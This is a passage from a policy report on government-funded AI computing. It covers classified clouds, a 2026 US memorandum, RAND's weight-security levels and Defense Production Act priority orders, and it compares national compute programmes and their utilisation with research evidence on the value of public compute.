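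Australia's way of paying for its classified cloud avoids some of these problems. In July 2024 its government committed at least A$2 billion (about US$1.3 billion) over ten years to a top-secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies. Amazon is to build three data centres for it at undisclosed sites, and the system is due to start work by 2027. The sum is small compared with the American request, and the plan predates the current generation of chips. But the ten-year commitment gave Amazon a reason to start building early, and slow construction was what held the American agencies back. The drawback is that the commitment ties Australia to one foreign supplier.

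### The June memorandum and its missing roadmap

Trump signed an order on AI in the armed forces and spy agencies on 5 June 2026, two weeks after the Times story. Most of the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), concerns how agencies buy and use AI models. Its computing provisions are in one paragraph, section 4(b).

Under that paragraph, the president's science adviser and the budget director had 90 days to draw up a roadmap with the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA. The roadmap was meant to ensure that no part of the national security apparatus runs short of computing power. It was to include "the commissioning of advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements" and a test range where agencies can try out AI systems for national security work.

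Trump's memorandum orders a plan for high-security computing facilities, but doesn't order their construction or provide any money. The facilities are "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress would have to fund them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* overstates this by describing the order as "driving the buildout" of the facilities. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, is closer to the text and lists the facilities among the topics the roadmap is to cover.

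The deadline was 3 September, but no roadmap seems to have been published, leaving companies that might build the facilities without a public document to plan from. The officials may have missed the date, or they may have finished the roadmap and kept it secret. The order does not require them to publish it, and a list of planned secret data centres is an obvious thing to classify.

Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to write baseline security practices for AI and methods for testing high-security systems. The roadmap, which had to include plans for high-security facilities, was due a month earlier, before those officials had to say what high security involves.

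### What counts as high security

The five-step scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest thing to a common security standard. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The paper sorts attackers by the people, time and money they could put into one operation, then sets out the protections that would probably stop each kind.

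| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical protections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Good passwords, prompt software updates |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Stronger login checks, encrypted storage, monitoring of staff devices |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, attacks staged by outside testers |
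| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption of weights even while in use, guarded sites, tight control of outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, hardware limits on outgoing data, strict checks on staff and suppliers |

The limit on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights while hardly affecting legitimate users. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the only cable out of the secure area can carry one megabit a second. Even with no other traffic, a thief would need about three months to copy the weights through it, and would have to stay undetected the whole time. The same cable could carry around 125,000 characters of text every second, enough for many analysts to read the model's answers.

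RAND wrote its security scale for AI companies, and a classified cloud doesn't automatically meet the highest level. Classified sites already have the isolated networks, guards and vetted staff, but their designers were mostly thinking of documents. They may not have allowed for flaws in the accelerator's own software or for components altered at the factory. Once an agency runs a company's best model, a foreign intelligence service that breaks in can steal the model as well as the agency's secrets.

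No AI company could meet the top security level when RAND published its report. Nevo and colleagues expected it to take years of work and help from the national security agencies, partly because some of the hardware did not yet exist. The SL5 Task Force, named after RAND's fifth level, has since been working on how a developer could get there, with separate strands on networks, machines, buildings, staff and suppliers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. All of this is design work, which is cheap compared with building a site that skilled attackers have tried and failed to break into.

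RAND did not estimate the cost of each level, but Huang's figures allow a rough calculation. Nvidia's share of a gigawatt is about $35 billion, which leaves $15 billion to $25 billion for the building, power, cooling and everything else. If security doubled those other costs and left chip prices unchanged, the total would rise by 30% to 42%, and $9 billion would buy 105 to 140 megawatts instead of 150 to 180. Protections that slow the chips down or require special versions of them would raise the cost further.

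Delay could cost more than construction. At early December's rents, a B200 that sits idle for a year until an official approves its hall loses more in potential rent than it cost to buy, and by then Nvidia has released a successor. Agencies would do better to start work on the halls first and order chips to arrive as the halls open. That is hard with emergency money, which usually has a spending deadline.

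### Jumping the queue with the Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can require American companies to accept certain defence orders and fill them first, so it can move ahead of other buyers without outbidding them. The Commerce Department runs this system for most industrial goods.

Each priority order is rated either DO or DX. DO orders go ahead of all ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders, which the Pentagon keeps for its most urgent programmes, go ahead of both. A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers, so an order for servers can also bring forward the memory and power supplies inside them. The act shields the company from damages claims by customers whose deliveries are delayed as a result.

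The government doesn't get a discount, and a company may refuse a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment. That exception could matter because sellers of computing time want larger advance payments than procurement law usually lets agencies make.

The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these orders a year, nearly all rated DO, and few outsiders notice. There is no public sign that an agency has used one to get accelerators ahead of a cloud company, but agencies don't announce individual orders, so it may have happened. The act has drawn public attention in AI for other reasons. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 during their dispute over terms of use.

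The case for trying it with chips is that the agencies need relatively few. Nvidia's share of a $9 billion project would be between $5 billion and $6 billion. In the quarter to late October the company sold that much to data centres about every five days. If it served the agencies first, its other customers would wait a few days longer, and the delay could be spread among them.

But a priority order makes another customer wait, and it may not be the one least harmed by the delay. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics warned that patients would face a shortage of Tepezza, its treatment for a serious eye disease, because its contract manufacturer had to give production slots to Covid-19 vaccines under priority orders. Few people would have put the eye drug first, but Horizon's patients had no say in the decision. With chips, Nvidia would choose whose delivery to postpone, and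 it could delay a university's small order more easily than one from Microsoft.

Critics also object that the law has drifted far from its purpose. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. This criticism applies better to the act's spending powers, for which the administration requested $30.4 billion in 2027, than to a purchase of computers for the NSA. It would be stronger if officials used priority orders for an AI company's data centre, arguing that AI in general is good for national defence.

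The act's reach is also limited. It binds Nvidia but not TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a priority order can change who gets the next finished chip far more easily than it can increase the number of chips. An agency that gets its chips first still needs a building with the power and cooling to run them. Since the act also covers construction equipment, officials might gain more by putting priority ratings on transformers and cooling systems for classified data halls.

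## What have national compute programmes bought, and are the machines used?

Civilian programmes don't need classified buildings, so they can get chips running sooner than spy agencies can. Matching the chips to users has proved harder. In mid-2026 Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs Britain's largest AI supercomputer, said on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast, *Node to Node*, that the machine was "full all the time now". India has signed up about seven times as many accelerators as that machine contains, but in October a senior Indian official admitted that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

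Announced budgets are a poor guide to what a programme has delivered. A government announces a sum, signs contracts, installs chips and assigns hours to applicants, who then have to run their programs. The figure usually shrinks at each step. The last figure is utilisation, the share of available accelerator time that is used, and programmes measure it differently. India's figures count GPUs assigned to users, while a supercomputer centre typically counts chips with a job running on them. Neither method measures how busy the chips are.

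| Programme | Public money | Accelerators | Who may use them, and at what price | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain: AI Research Resource | £225 million for Isambard-AI; over £1 billion planned by 2030 | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, plus machines at Cambridge | Researchers, public bodies, smaller companies; free | Isambard-AI full in mid-2026, with long queues |
| European Union: AI Factories | About €10 billion for all EuroHPC machines, 2021–2027 | 19 sites, some not yet running | Researchers, start-ups, smaller companies; mostly free | No common figure |
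| India: IndiaAI Mission | Budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion); ₹112 crore paid in GPU subsidies by mid-2025 | 38,231 signed up | Public bodies, researchers, start-ups; about ₹65 (70 US cents) an hour on average | About a fifth in early 2026 |
| Canada: Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Up to C$2 billion over five years | New public machines planned; companies rent their own | Researchers free; smaller companies get half to two thirds of their bill back | Requests and grants for research machines published |
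| South Korea: 2025 GPU purchase | 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) | About 13,000 | Model developers chosen by contest, researchers, start-ups; subsidised | No regular figure |
| Japan: cloud subsidies | ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million) approved in April 2024 | Owned by five cloud companies | Paying customers | No regular figure |
| United States: research resource pilot | $30 million, plus $80 million from companies | Time on existing machines | Researchers and teachers; free | No single figure |
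| United States: Frontier and Aurora | About $1.1 billion for the two | Over 100,000 | Researchers who publish their results; free | Published yearly |
| China: city vouchers and local centres | No national total | No reliable count | Start-ups and researchers; often 40–50% off | 20–30% at many sites in 2025 |

### Britain's full machine

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of government-funded university supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. They provide less than 0.04% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates the world had bought by the start of 2026. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that the machine went from concept to operation in under two years, while supercomputers of this size typically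 take three to five. The builders saved time by housing it in prefabricated modules.

The government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. The chips cost around £25,000 each (University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*), so they would account for about £136 million of the total. Its operators plan to run the machine for five years. If every chip ran continuously for that time, £225 million would come to about 94p per GPU-hour. If half the chips were idle, it would be £1.89. These figures may not include electricity and staff.

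Isambard-AI filled up gradually. TechFinitive reported that pilot projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours on its first 168 chips between January and early June 2025, roughly a sixth of what those chips could have provided. In January 2026 the full machine had more than 350 active projects, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to parliament (Narayan, 2026). By the summer nearly 4,000 people had used it. Emma Hindley, the official in charge of public compute, said on the same podcast as McIntosh-Smith that the machine still had spare capacity a few months earlier.

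Access is free, but companies have to contribute in other ways. The quickest route gives a small company up to 20,000 GPU-hours for early product development, to use within three months (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). Larger projects compete in occasional rounds. One round offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about 17% of the machine's annual capacity (*AI open access call*, 2026). Each project could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, so six requests of the maximum size would have used up the round.

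That round's rules also limit how much of a company's project the state can fund. For a small company, the computing time may make up at most 70% of the project's cost for industrial research, or 45% for work closer to a finished product. A small company that received computing time worth £700,000 would therefore have to spend at least £300,000 of its own money on an industrial research project, or about £856,000 on one closer to a finished product.

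Each applicant reviews up to five other proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified. The organisers sort proposals into three tiers and use a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones. The method is quick enough that the first projects could start on 24 August 2026, just over five weeks after applications closed on 17 July.

### What 67 million GPU-hours means

Start-ups can also apply through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that invests in British AI companies. The fund offers selected start-ups up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*. In its first three months, it received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, as it announced in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

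Supplying 67 million GPU-hours in a year would take about 7,650 accelerators running continuously. Isambard-AI could supply 71% of that if it had no other users. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per H100 hour, the 67 million hours would have cost about $157 million.

The applicants would not have bought nearly that much. A company has reason to ask for a free hour even if that hour is worth only 20 cents to it. Applicants who expect a partial award also have reason to ask for more than they need, and there is no penalty for doing so. If the fund had turned them down, some of the 200 would have rented from a commercial cloud and others would have dropped the project.

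Records from ARCHER2, another British research supercomputer, show that projects can use far less computing time than they are awarded. In the first quarter of 2026, one project used none of the 10,382 units set aside for it, while another used 83,580 of its 85,000, measured in ARCHER2's own units of computing time (ARCHER2, 2026). Projects rarely use their time evenly, so the first may have caught up later. ARCHER2 is also built for general science rather than AI.

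Applications for free hours can also understate demand. A company that needs 5 million hours gains little from an offer capped at 1 million, and a busy founder may not fill in the form. Still, the average request was about 335,000 hours, or 38 chips for a year, which is plausible for a young company that trains its own models. The fund responded to the rush of applications by doubling the computing time for its start-ups, but did not give the old or new number of hours. The hours that successful applicants use, or what they would pay for more, would measure demand better than the applications do.

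### Britain's two £750 million computers

Britain is planning two supercomputers. In January the science ministry, DSIT (2026), repeated a promise of up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh for general science. In June the prime minister announced another £750 million for an AI machine that will join AIRR. Both are part of the plan in the *UK Compute Roadmap* to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030 and modernise other public computers.

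The AI machine will mix chips from several makers. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to possible hosts, sets aside £150 million for an advance purchase commitment on new chips for inference and £250 million for other specialised hardware. The remaining £350 million must cover the data centre and chips from an established supplier. In late July DSIT was still looking for a host. It wants a first phase of up to 10 megawatts running in early 2028, and 20 to 30 megawatts in the 2029–30 financial year, which is less than AI companies often rent in a single contract.

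### The European Union's factories

The EU's AI Factories are supercomputers with services such as advice from engineers and help with data. The EU has chosen 19 to serve researchers, smaller companies and public bodies that train mid-sized models. The Next Web's *GPUaaS is reinforcing the illusion of European AI sovereignty* (2026) puts combined EU and national funding for EuroHPC at roughly €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. That sum also pays for supercomputers that predate the factories.

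*Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups*, by the think tank Interface, is the most detailed study of what companies want from AI factories. It looks at Poland, which has two, and draws on interviews with one factory operator, five start-ups and four research bodies or industry groups. Both factories launched as projects in 2025, but neither was running when Interface published the study in July 2026.

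Poland also lacked a legal way to give start-ups free computing time on its half of each Polish AI factory. The EU and the member state share the cost equally, so each controls half the hours. EU state-aid rules restrict governments from giving selected companies benefits that distort competition. An exemption covers the EuroHPC half, but Poland had not yet settled how to award its own. The operator expected other countries to face the same problem.

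Seven of the ten people interviewed said the cost of compute was an important constraint, and five worried about paperwork. One founder wanted a decision in "two, three, four weeks at most". Six were concerned about protecting their intellectual property, and six said a lack of usable data held them back. One company had already bought its own machines, mainly because of cost but also to protect its data.

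Founders disagreed about inference. One would leave it to commercial clouds, which have data centres around the world. Another pointed out that running a finished model for years costs more than training it. The operator plans to offer both training and inference.

Interface concludes that there is real demand for public compute in fields such as health, space and defence. It interviewed five start-ups from those fields, which is too few to establhow large the demand is, especially since they were discussing a free service they had not yet used. Interface acknowledges that it found no evidence on whether demand would exceed capacity. The interviews are more useful for identifying what would drive companies away, such as slow decisions or unclear terms for their data.

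The EU also wants several "gigafactories", much larger sites for training and running the biggest models. It has repeatedly postponed choosing the sites, and by July Interface expected a selection no earlier than the last quarter of 2026. Reports of the plan's size range from two sites to seven. The seven-site version would have four sites of about 75,000 GPUs and three of about 100,000, or about 600,000 GPUs in all. With Grace Blackwell chips, it would need about 1.25 gigawatts of power and cost $60 billion to $75 billion at the prices Jensen Huang gave in 2025. The EU originally announced €20 billion for five sites, so private investors would have to provide most of the money or the sites would have to shrink.

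In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would add "Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives" to build more infrastructure and support AI in strategic industries. The member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on it. Interface notes that nobody has settled how the initiatives would fit with the factories and gigafactories.

### India's cheap and underused GPUs

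India's government mostly does not own the GPUs in its programme. Cloud companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and those the government accepts supply the chips at the lowest bid. In a 2025 reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, the government said that the average lowest bid was ₹115 per GPU-hour and that the state would pay up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. Companies building large general-purpose models pay nothing, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

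The resulting prices are among the lowest anywhere. In July 2025 an H100 cost users ₹92 an hour, just over a dollar (Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025)). The government may recover some of its subsidy in shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government would get a small stake in Sarvam, whose models run on subsidised compute.

By March 2026 the programme had signed up 38,231 GPUs and approved 190 projects, including 78 with government bodies and 46 with start-ups and other small businesses, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). That month telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that only a fifth of the GPUs were in use. Around the same time, half the suppliers that SemiAnalysis asked had sold out.

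The Economic Times obtained more detailed figures from the programme's letter to its suppliers, and the website veda.ng repeats them. Suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, the programme had assigned 12,638 of them, and 7,418 were in use. The government has not published these figures. If they are right, most of the unused GPUs, more than 20,000, had not been assigned to a project. Some of those may not have been installed yet. By June 2025, suppliers had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs (Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*).

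Official figures for hours are harder to interpret. In August 2026 the government told parliament that it had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 1,064 GPUs busy for a year, less than 3% of the stock. The total probably excludes the large model builders, because in 2025 the government promised nearly 18 million hours to Sarvam alone (4,096 H100s for six months). The approved hours may not all have been used, and the government has given no total for hours used.

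In October, Business Standard reported two changes. The government is likely to encourage suppliers to rent GPUs to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, so that they stay profitable until Indian demand grows. In a new round for 10,000 more GPUs, it will also buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate the hours as people apply, which means taxpayers, rather than suppliers, would lose money on idle chips. At the average lowest bid, buying every hour would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half the programme's original budget.

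### Canada, South Korea and Japan

Canada's C$300 million AI Compute Access Fund pays up to two thirds of the cost when smaller companies buy computing time from a Canadian provider, and up to half when the provider is foreign. Companies can choose the chips and when to start, and the higher rate steers them towards domestic suppliers. The rest of the C$2 billion strategy goes mainly to new public supercomputers and private data centres. Companies can use the fund before any of these open, if they can find a provider with machines available.

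South Korea makes its developers compete for chips. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national AI models, gave them access to GPUs and data, and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews. Two teams, including the internet company Naver's, left the contest in January 2026. The government struggled to find a builder for its National AI Computing Centre. Two tenders in 2025 drew no bids because companies disliked the plan for 51% public ownership and the duty to buy back the state's shares on demand. After the government relaxed the terms, a group led by Samsung SDS made the only bid.

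Japan subsidises the suppliers of compute. In April 2024 its economy ministry approved up to ¥72.5 billion to help five companies buy AI servers, including ¥50.1 billion for Sakura Internet, a domestic cloud company. The subsidy covers up to half the cost of the equipment. The companies own the machines and find their own customers, so they share the loss if the chips sit idle. Japan also has a public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 H200 chips. Companies must pay to use it, which discourages them from requesting hours they don't need.

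### American researchers share borrowed time

The National AI Research Resource pilot, which started in January 2024, gives researchers one place to apply for time on existing government and university computers and for credits from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. It has no large machine of its own. By August 2025 it had supported about 400 research teams. The pilot was a very small start compared with the full version, on which an official task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. Company credits are also an unreliable basis for a permanent service, because the companies can stop giving them.

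The Energy Department has far more accelerators. Frontier at Oak Ridge has nearly 38,000 from AMD, and Aurora at Argonne has 63,744 from Intel. The department built both chiefly for scientific simulation. It awards about 60% of the hours on its largest machines through INCITE, its main competition for computing time. Companies and foreign researchers can apply, and they pay nothing if they publish the results. Proposals are usually due in June for projects that start the following January, which suits a physicist with a five-year grant much better than a start-up.

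In October 2025 the department announced larger AI machines with Nvidia, Oracle and AMD, including one at Argonne with 100,000 Blackwell chips. The companies would supply much of the equipment and capital, the department would provide sites and power, and they would share the computing time. This gets current chips into public laboratories sooner than an ordinary tender would, but leaves researchers with only part of the computing time.

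### China's vouchers and empty centres

Chinese cities were handing out computing vouchers while many local data centres were partly unused. Shenzhen, for example, offered up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year in vouchers for training AI models. Vouchers can get idle machines used because they lower the price for users without adding chips, but they do little for a centre that users would avoid at any price.

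MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused, according to estimates in the Chinese press. In July 2025 Reuters reported utilisation of 20% to 30% at many centres. Both reports describe similar causes. Local governments and companies with no experience of AI rushed to build after ChatGPT appeared, often in western provinces with cheap power. Many planned for training just as customers began to need more inference, which works better close to its users.

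The central government responded by reviewing new projects more strictly and planning a national network to sell spare capacity from many centres. The network faces a technical obstacle because the centres use different chips, from Nvidia, Huawei and others, and a program written for one may not run on another. Both news reports predate the shortage of 2026. Demand for inference is much higher now, so some of those centres have probably found customers.

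### Who publishes utilisation

The American energy laboratories report the utilisation of their main machines each year. ARCHER2's published figures also break utilisation down by project. Canada's research computing body publishes how much computing time researchers requested each year and how much it could grant, which shows the shortage even without a utilisation figure.

Programmes aimed at AI companies are less open about usage. Isambard-AI appears to have no regular series of usage figures, so the evidence that it is full comes from the people who run it. They have an interest in getting a bigger successor, though they are also in a position to know how full it is. EuroHPC lists the projects it awards time to, but the list doesn't show how much of that time they use. India's best figures reached the public through a newspaper, and China has no regular national series. Japan's subsidised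 companies treat usage figures as commercial information.

Without them, people use figures from elsewhere. The Next Web, for example, mentions average GPU usage of 5% in an article on European compute. That number comes from industry studies of companies' own clusters, so it doesn't show how heavily public supercomputers are used.

### Why machines stand idle while people queue

Most programmes serve only their own country's researchers and companies. Idle GPUs in India can't shorten a British queue for free hours on a particular machine unless somebody pays for them. Even within one country, there can be several reasons why people who want to use idle chips can't.

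The type of chip can make these machines harder to use. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA software, but Finland's LUMI supercomputer, part of the EuroHPC network, uses AMD chips, and India's offer includes Intel's Gaudi 2. Common programs run on these with few changes, but a start-up with specialised code may need weeks of an engineer's time to convert it. Two months of conversion would use up a third of a six-month award. EuroHPC opened a single entry point to its supercomputers in April 2026, but this doesn't make code portable between them. Britain's planned mix of new chips could cause the same difficulty, which is one reason the ministry wants a software layer to coordinate them.

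When applications are slow, GPUs without an approved project earn nothing, and a start-up that waits six months still has to pay salaries. India's figures suggest that assigning GPUs was a bigger obstacle than getting users to run them. Britain's July round shows that a public body can run a large competition and start the first projects just over five weeks after the deadline, though that is still longer than the Polish founder wanted to wait.

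Users also need money, data and skilled people. telecomlive blames low GPU use in India partly on the finances of the intended users. Even with a 40% discount, these companies must pay most of the bill. In Poland, one founder said that no hardware would help without data to train on. Skilled staff at a computing centre can make up for some of what a small company lacks, but they are scarce. Isambard-AI has a team of about 35 for nearly 4,000 users.

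Location matters most for inference. A company can train a model in a distant province and copy the result home, but a chatbot or a factory robot needs quick answers. The law can also require a job to run in a particular place. A hospital that must keep patient records in Europe can't use cheap, idle GPUs in Asia to process them.

Some idle time is deliberate. Slides on Isambard-AI from ExCALIBUR (2024), a British programme for supercomputer software, list "Prioritise fast access over total utilisation" among the needs of AI research. A researcher testing an idea wants a few chips now, so the centre has to keep some free. Very large jobs also cause gaps. If someone asks for 4,000 of Isambard-AI's chips at once, the centre has to leave chips idle as smaller jobs finish, until 4,000 are free. If 2,000 chips waited six hours on average, the machine would lose 12,000 GPU-hours, about 9% of a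 day's capacity. Short jobs can fill part of that gap, but a centre that insisted on 100% utilisation could hardly ever start its largest projects.

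## Should taxpayers pay for computing time for researchers and start-ups?

Long queues for a free supercomputer show demand for computing time, but they don't show that taxpayers should pay for it. The usual case for funding researchers rests on four claims: their research benefits people who don't pay for it, a shortage of compute holds it back, private funders won't make up the shortfall, and a public programme can pick the right users. If one of these claims fails, the money would probably do more good elsewhere. Start-ups need a separate argument, because their owners and investors keep much of the gains.

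### Who gains from research

A university team that publishes a faster way to find battery materials can't charge every company that uses it. Economists call such unpaid benefits spillovers. Investors fund less of this research than is worth doing because they would collect only part of its value.

Public research spending appears to bring large benefits on average. A UK government evidence review cites an estimate by the consultancy Frontier Economics that £100 million of such spending raises private-sector productivity by £40 million a year after six years. Estimates for American public research are several times higher. At the UK rate, the £225 million spent on Isambard-AI would add £90 million a year. Most of that would come after the machine's planned five-year life, because research findings remain useful after the hardware is retired.

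Frontier Economics' *Boosting productivity* warns against calculations like that one. The estimate is an average for all public research, may be too high, and doesn't predict the return on any particular investment. Research also needs people and data, so the value of an extra GPU-hour may range from nothing, for a team that has neither, to a great deal, for a team that lacks only compute.

Much of the benefit also goes abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that the United States captures about half of the productivity gains from its public non-defence research. A small country probably keeps less. This strengthens the case for countries to share the cost of machines, as the EU does, and weakens the claim that a national machine mainly benefits the country that paid for it.

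### Does a shortage of compute hold researchers back?

Companies now build nearly all the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them on their own, and universities produced one. Few universities could afford to compete, but they may not need to, because much useful research tests or adapts models that others have trained.

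*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. They typically had four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 57% of language researchers said that a lack of compute had stopped them running experiments. Fifteen respondents, under 7% of the sample, had access to about 86% of the GPUs. People who are short of compute have more reason to answer a survey about it, so these figures may overstate the problem.

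Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 500 American AI researchers for *Resource Democratization*. If their project's budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as researchers in companies. Over the previous two years, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

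Those answers date from mid-2022, before ChatGPT. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, rose from 2% of papers at eight leading AI conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Even in 2022, the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it. The shortage probably affects many more researchers now, though compute hasn't necessarily overtaken people as their main need.

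Among published papers, the link between compute and influence is weak. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and could work out the computing power behind 5,360 of them. For 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of these papers by computing power used 84% to 90% of the total but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking.

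These are only correlations, and poor data may make them look weaker than they are. Of the 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could check against the first author's own account, 46% reported fewer GPUs than the author had used. Published papers also don't show which projects researchers dropped because they lacked the hardware. A laboratory with four GPUs picks questions it can answer with four GPUs, and may do very well with them.

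### What researchers do with more hours

The best evidence on results comes from XSEDE, a network of American supercomputers that ran until 2022 with funding from the National Science Foundation. Reviewers judged how much computing time each project needed without knowing how much was available. The organisers then used a formula to cut the awards to fit the supply. Two projects with the same needs could therefore get different amounts of time, depending on how busy the machines were that quarter.

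Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, used those cuts to study 711 projects. Researchers who received an extra 10 percentage points of their recommended time published about 15% more papers and moved towards newer, less popular topics. Their papers appeared in journals of similar standing but were cited less often, perhaps because fewer people were working on those topics.

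An effect of 15% is surprisingly large, because researchers would normally run their most promising calculations first, so a cut should eliminate only the least useful ones. The sample leaves out projects that produced no paper, and its most common fields were materials research and biophysics rather than AI. The result is still much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it shows only the effect of more hours on projects that already have some, not what happens to applicants who get none.

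*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) examines 184 American universities that installed their first computers at different times between 1950 and 1970. It compares subjects that had relied heavily on hand calculation with subjects that had not, before and after the computer arrived. After ten years, the calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences had gained about 15% in output and about 22% in citations per paper relative to the others. Computers helped most where researchers already knew what they wanted to calculate. A few hundred more GPUs are unlikely to have as large an effect as a university's first computer, but the same reasoning suggests giving them to fields with a backlog of calculations.

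The benefit also varied by field. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon and Ngo, 2014) compared universities with and without their own supercomputers, and found that having one made research more efficient in chemistry, civil engineering and physics, but not in computer science or economics. Chemistry departments with a supercomputer were twice as efficient as those without, according to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015). However, strong departments may be better at getting supercomputers, and the result for computer science predates large language models. *Powering Innovation* (Wang, Huynh and Tang, 2026) partly addresses the first problem by tracking changes over time. It found that universities that gained a computing platform became more efficient at research than those that didn't, and that the size of the gain depended partly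 on whether they had leading researchers.

None of these studies tests the AI programmes of the 2020s. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) names the lack of evidence on workable remedies for unequal access to AI research as a key gap. Britain could help to fill it with a study that would cost very little compared with the machine. Its July round included a partial lottery, so the government could compare what applicants who won and lost the draw went on to publish.

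### Would anyone else pay?

Rich universities already buy their own machines. MIT recently added 308 GPUs for general use by its researchers, alongside 384 that individual research leaders own, according to its *New research computing services available*. The *Compute Governance Guidelines* (2024) of Harvard's Kempner Institute describe a plan for one of the largest academic AI clusters in the world, with its own engineers. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropic organisation paid to set up the institute.

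Some academic computing capacity is unused. The National Research Platform, through which American campuses share computers, used an average of 800 of its 1,465 GPUs each day in 2025 (Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses*). Some researchers who are short of compute might need an introduction to that network more than a new supercomputer, if its GPUs suit their work.

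Private money is a small part of the total and favours famous institutions. Among the roughly 15% of foundation-model papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder, about 85% had money from government, 29% from companies and 10% from foundations. Wealth is uneven even among leading research universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) covers 146 of them. In states that qualify for a federal programme to help weaker research regions, the median university spent $6.1 million a year on computing research, compared with $14.9 million in other states.

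At most universities, therefore, nobody but the government will pay for researchers' computing time, though a few have other funding. That is a reason to give publicly funded time to researchers whose own institutions have no machines. American national systems have mostly done the opposite, with researchers at the most research-intensive universities using about three quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023.

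### Choosing who gets the hours

A programme that gives away computing time has to ration it, and expert reviewers can help by trimming requests. The average XSEDE project in Boudou and McKeon's study asked for 61.5 million units of computing time. Reviewers recommended 41.7 million, about a third less, and the project received 35.7 million because computing time was short.

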